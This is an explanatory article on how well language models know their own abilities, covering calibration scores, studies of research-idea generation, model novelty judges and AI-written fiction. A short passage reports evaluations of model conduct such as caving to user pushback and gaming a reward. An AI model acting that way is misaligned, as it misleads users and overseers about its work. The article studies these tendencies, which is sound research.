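# What language models know about their own capabilities

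## What it means for a model to know its own abilities

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how text continues, then trained further to follow instructions. People use these models for jobs as different as repairing software and drafting speeches. Increasingly, they also run them as agents, which take long series of actions on their own, such as searching, running code, sending messages and handing work to other programs. Models do some of these jobs much better than others. An agent that misjudges its own strengths will start work it cannot finish or hand off work it would have done well.

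Capability self-knowledge is the match between what a model says or assumes it can do and what it does when tested. Suppose a model is said to be weak at generating new scientific hypotheses and strong at writing persuasive fiction. It helps to ask what would make this description true before asking whether the model knows it.

Calling a model "weak" or "strong" at something requires a set of tasks, a way of scoring them and a standard of comparison. A hypothesis might count as successful if an expert approves of it, or only if an experiment later supports it. A model could be better than most graduate students at generating hypotheses and still be weak at it compared with its own fiction writing. The same model may also do well with a literature search tool and an hour of computing but badly with a one-line prompt. The model has to be trying, too, because refusing to write a persuasive story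 about a fake cure doesn't show whether it could write one. A single success is little evidence of ability, since the model may have been lucky or may have seen the idea in its training text. Here, a capability therefore means what a model can do when it tries, under stated conditions such as tools, time and prompt. A capability profile is the model's measured performance across many kinds of task.

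Now suppose the statement is true and the model, when asked, agrees with it. That is one correct self-report (any statement a model makes about itself), but it is weak evidence that the model knows its own abilities. The model might have been describing AI assistants in general, in which case it would have given the same answer even if its strengths had been reversed. A self-report is reliable if it would have been different had the test results been different, and checking that takes many tasks or many models. A reliable report does not require introspection. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) counts a self-report as a success whenever it agrees with the model's observed behaviour, whether the model introspected, picked up a hint from the prompt or simply knew what such systems usually do. Privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer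 with the same evidence lacks, is a separate claim and is harder to establish.

### Ability, knowledge and tendency

*Don't Ask* (2026) notes that most research on what models know about themselves concerns factual self-knowledge. The typical question is whether a model can tell which trivia questions it will get right. There are two reasons not to assume that good results on this question extend to a model's knowledge of its abilities in general.

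*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The probe used the model's activations, the numbers its network computes internally, recorded after the model had read the question and before it began to answer. A probe trained on trivia also predicted success on quite different knowledge questions, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. It did less well on questions that needed mathematical reasoning.

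The other reason concerns privileged access. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would be right, using either that model's own activations or another model's. On the full test sets, the model's own activations gave no clear advantage. But two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so one model's activations could substitute for the other's. When the researchers looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations did better in all nine factual comparisons, by about 5%. They found no such advantage in mathematics. Their explanation is that when a model retrieves a fact from its own memory, the retrieval leaves a trace that only that model has.

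Both experiments read signals inside the network, which a model does not necessarily put into words. The behavioural evidence is consistent with their results, though. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim research report, describes differences between factual and reasoning questions, and between multiple-choice and short-answer formats, in how well models assess their own confidence. Producing a hypothesis looks a lot more like reasoning than recalling a fact, so the encouraging results from the factual research may well not apply to it, although the scoring methods do.

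Tendencies are a different matter again. "Would I give in if a user pushed back?" is a question about what a model tends to do, which researchers call a propensity, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws the line in just those terms: what the subject can do against what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. For a capability, the probability of success on a task is

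$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task and $a$ the steepness of the curve. More ability always helps. For a propensity, success requires $\theta$ to fall inside a band from $b_l$ to $b_u$:

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

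with $A$ scaling the peak to 1. Their example is a choice between ten dollars for certain, thirty dollars with a 50% chance and five hundred with a 1% chance. The thirty-dollar gamble is worth most on average (fifteen dollars, against ten and five). A reckless model picks the five hundred, a timid one picks the ten, and both fail by having the wrong amount of risk aversion. If the upper limit $b_u$ goes to infinity, so that too much is never a problem, the formula turns back into the one for capabilities.

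Models predict their own tendencies poorly. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how they would behave across nine evaluations, mostly of conduct such as caving to pushback or gaming a reward. The correlation between the models' answers and their actual behavior was only +0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This result may not carry over to abilities. Blandfort and Pawar also estimated how much of the reliably measurable variation is specific to the particular model rather than common to all of them. The share was about 0.04 for ability, since models largely find the same exam subjects hard, and about 0.97 for some tests of whether agents follow policies. A model with a decent general idea of what AI systems find difficult could therefore predict its own exam results quite well, but it could infer almost nothing from that idea about how it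 behaves as an agent. The ability estimate comes from exam subjects, so models may not resemble one another as closely in other respects, such as how well they write fiction compared with how well they generate hypotheses.

### Three levels of self-report

A model's self-report about ability can be about a single task ("this function will pass its tests"), a kind of task ("I am weak at new hypotheses") or its ability overall ("I get most things right"). Accuracy at one of these levels does not guarantee accuracy at another.

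Suppose the model in the running example succeeds on 20% of hypothesis tasks and 80% of fiction tasks, with equal numbers of each. If it estimates 50% for both, its overall average is correct, but each estimate is off by 30 points. If it estimates 5% and 65%, its average is 15 points too low, but the difference between the two is correct. The second pair of estimates is more useful for deciding which work to give the model.

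Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LADDER*, measured these two errors separately. They asked 18 models to estimate their own accuracy in each of 20 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and compared the estimates $\hat p_d$ with the measured accuracies $p^*_d$. With $D$ subjects, the overall bias is

$$b = \frac{1}{D}\sum_d (\hat p_d - p^*_d)$$

and the shape error, which is what remains after removing the average from both sides, is

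$$e_{\text{shape}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_d \big|(\hat p_d - \bar{\hat p}) - (p^*_d - \bar p^*)\big|.$$

GPT-5.4 answered 82.8% of the questions correctly, with almost no bias (+0.008) and a shape error of 0.195. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 92.8% correctly but had a bias of −0.682, so it estimated its accuracy at roughly 25%. Its shape error was lower, at 0.103.

A bias of −0.682 is too large to explain away, but the shape errors could come from small samples. Yin and colleagues scored each session of 50 questions separately, which leaves an average of two or three questions per subject, and an accuracy measured on three questions can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A model whose true accuracy was 83% in every subject, and which said exactly 83% each time, would still show a shape error of about 0.2. At 93%, the error would be about 0.11. DeepSeek-V4-Pro therefore badly misjudged its overall accuracy but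 shows no detectable error in judging how its accuracy varied by subject, though a model that gets nearly everything right has little variation to misjudge. GPT-5.4 judged its overall accuracy correctly, but the data don't establish whether it knew how its accuracy varied by subject.

Yin and colleagues also tried several ways of estimating a model's accuracy from the feedback of simulated users. For 14 of the 18 models, applying one overall average to every subject beat the subject-by-subject statistical estimates. Thin data probably help to explain this result too. A capability profile that treats hypotheses and fiction separately needs many more than three tasks of each kind.

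### Scoring predictions about single tasks

In-advance confidence is a model's stated probability, before it attempts a particular task, that it will succeed. After-the-fact confidence is its stated probability that work it has already produced is correct. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, point out that researchers have studied after-the-fact confidence at length and in-advance confidence much less, although an agent can use only in-advance confidence when deciding whether to start a task. All the models they tested were overconfident. A model that reasons privately before it replies can solve a short task in full and then report its "in-advance" confidence, so Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning allowance to zero for their single-step coding tasks.

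Most of what follows uses four scores. Suppose a model attempts $N$ tasks. For task $i$, it gives a probability $p_i$ of success, and the outcome $y_i$ is 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails.

Overconfidence is the average predicted success rate minus the actual one:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i.$$

A negative value means underconfidence.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual success rates: of the tasks to which a model gives 0.7, it should solve about 70%. To measure it, researchers sort the predictions into bins $B_m$ of similar probability, take the gap between the average stated probability and the success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by how many predictions each bin holds. The result is the expected calibration error:

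$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates calibration error using ten bins of equal width. Other researchers use ten bins holding equal numbers of predictions. The choice can change the result, so calibration errors from different papers are only roughly comparable.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome:

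$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. A model that says 0.5 every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks one will solve than to tasks one will fail. Pair every solved task with every failed one. AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the solved task got the higher probability, with ties counting half:

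$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_s n_f}\sum_{i\,\text{solved}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{failed}} \Big(\mathbb{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[p_i = p_j]\Big)$$

where $n_s$ and $n_f$ are the numbers of solved and failed tasks. Chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1.0. Only the order counts: knocking 0.2 off every prediction leaves AUROC unchanged.

Two small cases show how much these measures can differ. In the first, a model predicts a 0.8 chance of success on each of ten tasks and solves eight. The average prediction equals the success rate, so overconfidence is 0. The calibration error is also 0 because all the predictions fall in one bin. The Brier score is $(8 \times 0.2^2 + 2 \times 0.8^2)/10 = 0.16$. All 8 × 2 = 16 pairs of a solved and a failed task are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5.

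In the other case, a model solves four tasks out of ten, having predicted a 0.9 chance of success on each of those four and 0.7 on each of the six it fails. Its average prediction is $(4 \times 0.9 + 6 \times 0.7)/10 = 0.78$ against a success rate of 0.4, so it is overconfident by 0.38. The calibration error is $0.4 \times |1 - 0.9| + 0.6 \times |0 - 0.7| = 0.46$. It is larger than the overconfidence because the predictions on the solved tasks were 0.1 too low, which adds to the calibration error but offsets some of the overconfidence on the failed tasks. The Brier score is $(4 \times 0.1^2 + 6 \times 0.7^2)/10 = 0.298$. The solved task has the higher prediction in all 24 pairs of a solved and a failed task, so AUROC is 1.0.

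| | Says 0.8 on all ten, solves eight | Says 0.9 on the four it solves, 0.7 on the six it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.38 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.46 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.298 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The overconfident model has a worse Brier score than a model that assigns 0.5 to every task, but its predictions are more useful to anyone who has seen its track record. That person can use a cut-off of 0.8 to separate the tasks it will complete from those it will fail, with no errors on these ten tasks. No cut-off helps with the model that always predicts 0.8, because its predictions are accurate for that kind of task overall but don't show which individual tasks it will complete. Without someone to apply the cut-off, the overconfident model would attempt all ten tasks and fail six.

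Ten tasks are also far too few to judge a model's calibration. A model that states 80% confidence but has a true success rate of 60% would still solve eight or more of the ten about one time in six, and would then look well calibrated.

Li and colleagues include a cruder measure, a "knowledge boundary" test in which the model says yes or no to whether it knows how to solve a problem. The score is how often that answer matches the result. A model that solves 90% of the problems and always says yes would score 0.9 with no self-knowledge. They sensibly keep this test separate from their calibration test.

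### The first large measurements

Much of this vocabulary entered language model research through *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic of models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). In the first tests, the models answered multiple-choice questions by picking a lettered option, and the largest models' probabilities matched their success rates well. But replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration.

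They then tried two kinds of self-assessment. One, which they called P(True), measures after-the-fact confidence. The model writes an answer, sees it again as a proposed answer, and judges whether it is true or false. The score is the probability it assigns to "true". With no examples in the prompt, the scores were close to 50% and weren't very informative. With twenty worked examples, they became reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were right much more often than answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them helped further, mainly where answers were short.

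P(IK), for "I know", is the in-advance version. Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each trivia question 30 times, took the fraction of correct answers as the target, and trained an extra output on the model to predict that fraction from the question alone. So P(IK) is a number from added machinery and does not show what a model would say if asked. (They also tried training the model to state a percentage in words, and dropped it when early experiments showed no major gain.)

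On new trivia questions P(IK) was very well calibrated. On other kinds of task the picture was mixed, as the AUROC and Brier scores of the largest model show:

| Task | Trained on trivia only (AUROC / Brier) | Trained on the first four tasks (AUROC / Brier) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
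| Writing Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

With training on trivia alone, the model already ranked arithmetic problems very well (0.928), but its probabilities were inaccurate, with a Brier score more than four times as high as after arithmetic was added to the training. On the last-word task, it gave low probabilities throughout and did worse than a constant 0.5 would have. Outside trivia, its errors were mostly underconfident. Broader training improved ranking on the maths word problems, which neither version had trained on, but the typical error changed from underconfidence to overconfidence. On this evidence, good calibration on one kind of task is a poor guide to calibration on another.

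P(IK) changed with conditions, as a capability estimate should. The model gave itself an 18% chance of knowing which state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013. That estimate rose to 78%, with no extra training, when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) only measures how hard a question is in general. They took two models of the same size and design, trained on different text, and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right (650 for one model, 826 for the other). The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only the other got right. For the second model, the averages were 0.477 and 0.409. P(IK) is therefore partly specific to the model, but the difference is only about six percentage points.

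Most of the models in the study lacked the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The few assistant-style models looked badly calibrated until a single adjustment made their probabilities less extreme. Every task in the table also has a correct answer that a program can check, unlike proposing a new hypothesis or writing a persuasive story.

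## Uneven abilities: scientific hypotheses and persuasive fiction compared

A model can do expert work on one task and fail at a similar one that people would find no harder. This is usually called the "jagged frontier", after a 2023 experiment in which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave management consultants access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it finished about 12% more work and were about 25% faster. On a business problem that the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it.

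Models have improved greatly since then but are still uneven. In October 2026 Chandra and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, got the right final answer on 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in the company's research operation succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involve launching them, and 25% of those that involve writing the code that serves finished models to users. Model rankings also change with the task. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee used an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Astra led overall, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering it trailed Fable 5.1,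 164 to 167.

Profiles like these go out of date quickly. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%.

Hypotheses and fiction are harder to place on such a profile because someone has to judge them, and the verdict depends a lot on who judges.

### Ideas before and after the experiment

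The best-known evidence that models are good at generating research ideas comes from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). The study compared people's ideas for natural language processing research with ideas from an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every idea had to propose a new way of prompting models. Forty-nine researchers wrote one idea each, and the agent produced ideas on the same topics. A model then rewrote all the ideas in one style, after which experts in a small trial could tell AI ideas from human ones only at chance level. Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the ideas without knowing where they came from and rated the AI ideas significantly more novel. They may also have found them slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to settle that.

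For each of seven topics, the agent retrieved up to 120 papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas. About 5% of these survived the removal of near-duplicates, leaving roughly 200 distinct ideas per topic. A model then ranked the remaining ideas by comparing them in pairs. Models were poorly calibrated when asked to score papers outright, but given one accepted and one rejected conference paper, the ranker picked the accepted one 71% of the time. Even so, when one of the researchers chose the best ideas by hand, only 17 of the 49 matched the ranker's choices. The reviewers were therefore reading ideas selected from a large pool, which isn't what a user gets by asking a model for an idea.

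An idea can sound good and still not work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the earlier study, 24 from the AI agent and 19 from people. Each researcher named preferred topics and then received an idea at random, without being told its source. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the core method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code blind. The average scores, out of 10, were:

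| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After the experiments, the AI ideas scored between one and two points lower on every measure. The human ideas' scores barely changed, except for the overall score. The difference between the two drops was statistically significant on all four measures, and the AI ideas lost the lead they had held before the experiments.

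It is less clear whether the AI ideas ended up worse than the human ideas. They scored lower on everything, but with only 43 ideas, those differences could be chance. When Si and colleagues treated all 181 reviews as separate data points, the human ideas scored significantly higher on everything but novelty. But each project had four or five reviews, so the reviews aren't independent, and the more cautious analysis is more reliable.

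The study also casts doubt on rating ideas only by reading them. Scores given before the ideas were carried out correlated only weakly with scores given afterwards. For the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement scores was moderately negative.

The experiment required both sides to keep each idea's core method fixed, which was artificial because real research ideas change as results come in. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, traced eight projects in machine learning and language processing, and in each one a specific result or paper caused the decisive change to the idea. The experiment therefore tested only the first version of each idea, and a researcher or agent who revises well could do better than that version suggests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also far behind the models of late 2026, so its scores don't measure what models can do now.

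### Judges who disagree about novelty

Few developers can spend a hundred hours of expert time on each idea, and many let another model judge novelty. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 automated research systems and found a reported method for checking whether an idea was new in only 38% of them.

How good are models as judges? Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, built a benchmark called RQ-Bench from 746 computer science papers. A model reads earlier work that one of these papers drew on and writes five research questions. Judges compare them with the question that the paper's authors actually pursued. In 50 cases, two model judges and two human experts assessed which question was less obvious, GPT-5.5's best or the authors':

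| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |
| Expert 1 | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 19 | 28 | 3 |

Sinhahajari and colleagues call the model judges' enthusiasm a "novelty mirage", but some of it probably comes from the scoring rule. In each case, the model judges scored five questions from GPT-5.5 and one from the authors, and GPT-5.5 won if any of its five beat the authors' question. If all six were equally good and scores never tied, GPT-5.5 would win 5/6 of the time, or 83%. Gemini's 82% is therefore much weaker evidence of bias than it looks.

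The experts compared questions one pair at a time, and they leaned the other way. Expert 1's verdict is decisive. Expert 2's 28 to 19 split could easily be luck, since 47 coin tosses would give a split at least that lopsided about one time in four. The authors' questions are also a demanding standard, because they come from published papers that were among the most cited in their subfields.

The way the judges were asked also mattered. When they scored each question separately, both rated GPT-5.5 above the authors on non-obviousness in 27% of cases. When they saw the questions side by side, that rose to 49%. The experts complained that many of the model's questions were narrow, often a small tweak to one background paper. The model judges missed this when scoring novelty but identified it when asked about it. Gemini rated how closely each question stuck to a single source on a scale from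 0 to 3, giving the authors' questions an average of 0.47 and GPT-5.5's an average of 1.35.

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, systematically varied the judge's prompt. They collected papers submitted to a large machine learning conference whose reviewers had agreed on how original they were, and added ideas written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Telling a judge that reviewers had found one idea of a pair novel and the other not could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs and move its accuracy by over 50 points. Dropping the instruction not to credit trivial ideas raised one judge's score by 12.7 points and lowered another's by 8.2. Longer reasoning and a search for related work helped little.

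In the same paper, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs of ideas blind, preferred the human idea every time and judged none of the AI ideas novel. Of these pairs, 25 were ones that the paper's strongest model judge had got wrong, so the check is good evidence against that judge, but it's poor evidence about what a current model with a search tool can propose. The human ideas came from accepted papers in the top tenth of their area. The model that generated the AI ideas was already a year old and got only the name of a research area and one attempt, with no access to the literature. Sternlicht and colleagues chose a weak generator on purpose, because they needed ideas they could safely assume were less novel.

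The largest set of expert ratings covers other sciences. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, and extracted the puzzle each addressed. They had 26 models propose hypotheses for these puzzles. Then 6,749 scientists rated the hypotheses for puzzles from their own papers, scoring novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea. When models rated the hypotheses on the same scales, the correlation with the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35. The models' ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale, so mediocre and excellent ideas received similar scores.

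Scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as less novel but were more willing to adopt them, so a model could score badly partly because it proposed something they hadn't thought of. Senior scientists were less willing to adopt AI hypotheses, although they didn't rate their quality any lower.

The ratings do show that the ability itself is uneven. Scientists rated hypotheses in social science as less novel, less feasible and less probable than those in any other field. All 26 models also proposed null hypotheses (that one thing has no effect on another) less often than people, who propose few themselves.

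Better judges seem possible. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on the scientists' ratings, and it picked the more novel of two biology hypotheses 69% of the time. The judges that developers already use did about as well as chance. In a separate dataset, human reviewers of conference papers agreed with one another on 61% of comparisons.

Even a good reader can judge an idea only from its text. Li and Chen showed a judge 26 pairs, each containing an idea that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite of it. The judge preferred the rewrite in ten pairs.

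### Solving a stated problem and choosing a worthwhile one

All this is hard to reconcile with AI results in mathematics from 2026, which a system short of ideas would be unlikely to produce. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. AI systems settled other well-known open problems later in the year.

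But Erdős had chosen the problem, and mathematicians can check a proof. Ding and colleagues argue that automated research has succeeded most clearly where a program checks what the model proposes. One of their examples is FunSearch, which made mathematical advances by keeping only the model-written programs that passed an automatic test. With a reliable checker, a model can be useful even if it produces thousands of bad ideas for each good one. Without one, somebody has to decide which idea to work on for the next month. Researchers call the ability to make that choice well "research taste", and the evidence that models are weak is strongest for this ability.

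*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 model-written proposals with papers that human researchers published in four areas of AI. The proposals came closer to each community's research directions than to its concrete approaches. This comparison alone would penalise even a brilliant idea if nobody else had it. But experts also reviewed a selection of proposals blind and rated them below the human papers, with the largest gap in expected success. They gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which suggests that most of these unusual ideas were weak.

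There is also evidence that models sometimes come up with ideas researchers will want to pursue. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the abstracts of 30 conference papers from 2025 and had it write 100 research proposals from each. Of the 3,000 proposals, 407 (14%) included at least one contribution that later papers made and none that earlier papers had already made. The model hadn't read the later papers, which appeared after March 2026, because its training data ended in January. The count is rough because another model did the matching, using only the eight nearest papers from each of the earlier and later groups. It's also hard to say whether 14% is good without the same figure for human researchers.

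Models have trouble both writing good proposals and recognising them. In *TASTE*, published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. In a rerun in November, two newer models scored near chance and another scored below it. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the decline may not be real. But there was no sign of improvement, even though models were getting much better at nearly everything else over the same period.

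Other researchers have models carry out a whole project instead of only proposing one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test of whether agents could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the original method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and their best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. The test covered only one method, a published success that most human researchers given the same assignment would probably not match either. But Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw something similar when it let several 2026 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, run training research without internet access. The models differed a lot in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but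 none produced a fundamentally new method.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, gives the most detailed account of where such projects go wrong. A team led from Princeton gave agents the central research questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars for model use and computing. The researchers who had written those papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both, but they knew that an AI had written them and may have favoured their own approach. The agents' logs are stronger evidence. The agents had proposed directions that the reviewers found impressive, then dropped them within a day based on low-quality or synthetic data. They didn't return to the ambitious versions, although they spent less than half of their model budget.

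R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the scores were 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had also reviewed their own drafts. Across ten rounds on one paper, those reviews never recommended acceptance, and most were "weak reject", while the human experts rejected the work outright. The agents' reviews were therefore fairly accurate, and the agents responded to them by adding caveats.

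The agents had good ideas but abandoned them, so the problem was not a shortage of ideas. An evaluator who read only the final papers would have called the agents weak at forming hypotheses, though one who read only the first day's proposals might have called them strong.

Epoch AI's tests show that a general benchmark poorly predicts how well models do ordinary work. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported results on regular jobs of Epoch's staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against Epoch's standard for people. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie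 on Epoch's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is one cause of misjudgment.

### Fiction that readers like

The second half of the example, that the model is strong at persuasive fiction, means both that readers think the fiction is good and that it changes what they believe.

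Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested the first. Graduates of leading American creative writing programmes wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. Without knowing which excerpts were AI-written, 28 readers with creative writing degrees and 516 college-educated general readers compared AI and human excerpts in pairs, choosing which was better written and which was closer to the author's style.

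In another condition, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. Training it and generating the text cost $81 for a typical author.

The paper's results are odds ratios, and these are easy to misread. The ratio compares the odds of readers choosing the AI text with the odds of their choosing the human text. If readers choose the AI text with probability $p$, the first odds are $p/(1-p)$ and the second are $(1-p)/p$. The ratio between them is

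$$\text{OR} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2.$$

So an odds ratio of 8.16 means that readers chose the AI text about 74% of the time, and not the 89% that a reader used to ordinary odds might assume. Chakrabarty and colleagues give that same 74% among their own estimates. The formula turns the other ratios into percentages too:

| Readers and question | Prompted: odds ratio | Prompted: AI text chosen | Fine-tuned: odds ratio | Fine-tuned: AI text chosen |
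|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained readers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

With ordinary prompting, trained readers thought the human excerpt was better written nearly three times out of four, while general readers judging the same kind of text leaned towards the AI excerpt. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI text. Any single number for "literary writing" in a capability profile would therefore be wrong for some readers.

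Neither group is obviously the right one to ask. The trained readers agreed moderately well on prompted texts, at 0.58 for style and 0.41 for quality, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they had also written the human excerpts (nobody judged their own), so the judges and the human writers shared the same training and perhaps the same taste. The general readers hardly agreed at all, at 0.10 and 0.08. Their 57% averages very different tastes, so it wouldn't help much in predicting whether a particular reader will enjoy a story.

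Fine-tuning seems to have removed recognisable habits. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, those the detector scored as more machine-like did worse with trained readers, and the density of clichés explained about 16% of that effect. The penalty largely disappeared after fine-tuning. The prompted results therefore measured the model's default style as much as a limit on what it could write. However, an agent running on the ordinary model can't count the fine-tuned model's results as its own, because the two are different systems.

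The texts in the study are also all short. A 450-word excerpt needs a voice and some good sentences, but not a plot that holds together for 300 pages. Elkins (2026), in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, argues that models still struggle with long fiction, partly because an event in a good plot should surprise the reader when it happens and seem inevitable afterwards. Writers get that effect by planning backwards from the ending and planting clues, but a model in its ordinary mode commits to its text from beginning to end. She also cites a study by Rettberg and Wigers of 11,800 stories that one model wrote from a single prompt. The overwhelming majority had the same plot, in which someone lives in or returns to a small town and resolves a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition.

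Elkins is careful about how much she concludes from this. Her laboratory is studying complete AI-written novels and has found, in preliminary work, that the same model writes markedly different fiction depending on the prompt, the workflow and how people access it. Generating 11,800 stories from one prompt tests that prompt very well, but it is a weak test of the model, just as the professor's 30 comparisons were a weak test of what models can propose.

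### Fiction that changes minds

Readers can admire a story without changing their beliefs, or be moved by one they find clumsy. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked about quality and style but didn't measure beliefs, so their results can't show whether the stories were persuasive. Elkins warns that a machine that mastered fiction would be a powerful means of manipulation, which is a reason to test models for this ability but not evidence that they have it.

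In a proper test, researchers would ask readers for their views on a question, then randomly assign them to read an AI-written story that bears on it, a human-written story with the same message, or an unrelated story. They would ask for the readers' views again immediately afterwards and some weeks later. The unrelated story controls for the drift in people's answers when they are asked the same question twice. The human-written story is needed because nearly any competent story might shift opinion a little, so a shift alone wouldn't show that the model is especially persuasive. The later measurement would show whether any change in views lasts.

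Experiments in which a model argues with people or chats with them about politics are no substitute for tests of persuasive fiction. A story conveys its claims through what happens to the characters, instead of stating them openly where the reader can dispute them, and the writer also has to keep the reader interested. A model could easily be good at arguing and poor at persuasive fiction, or the reverse. Length also matters, because readers may need to spend time with a character before the character's fate can change their minds.

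### How far the example holds

| Ability | Test | Judge | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
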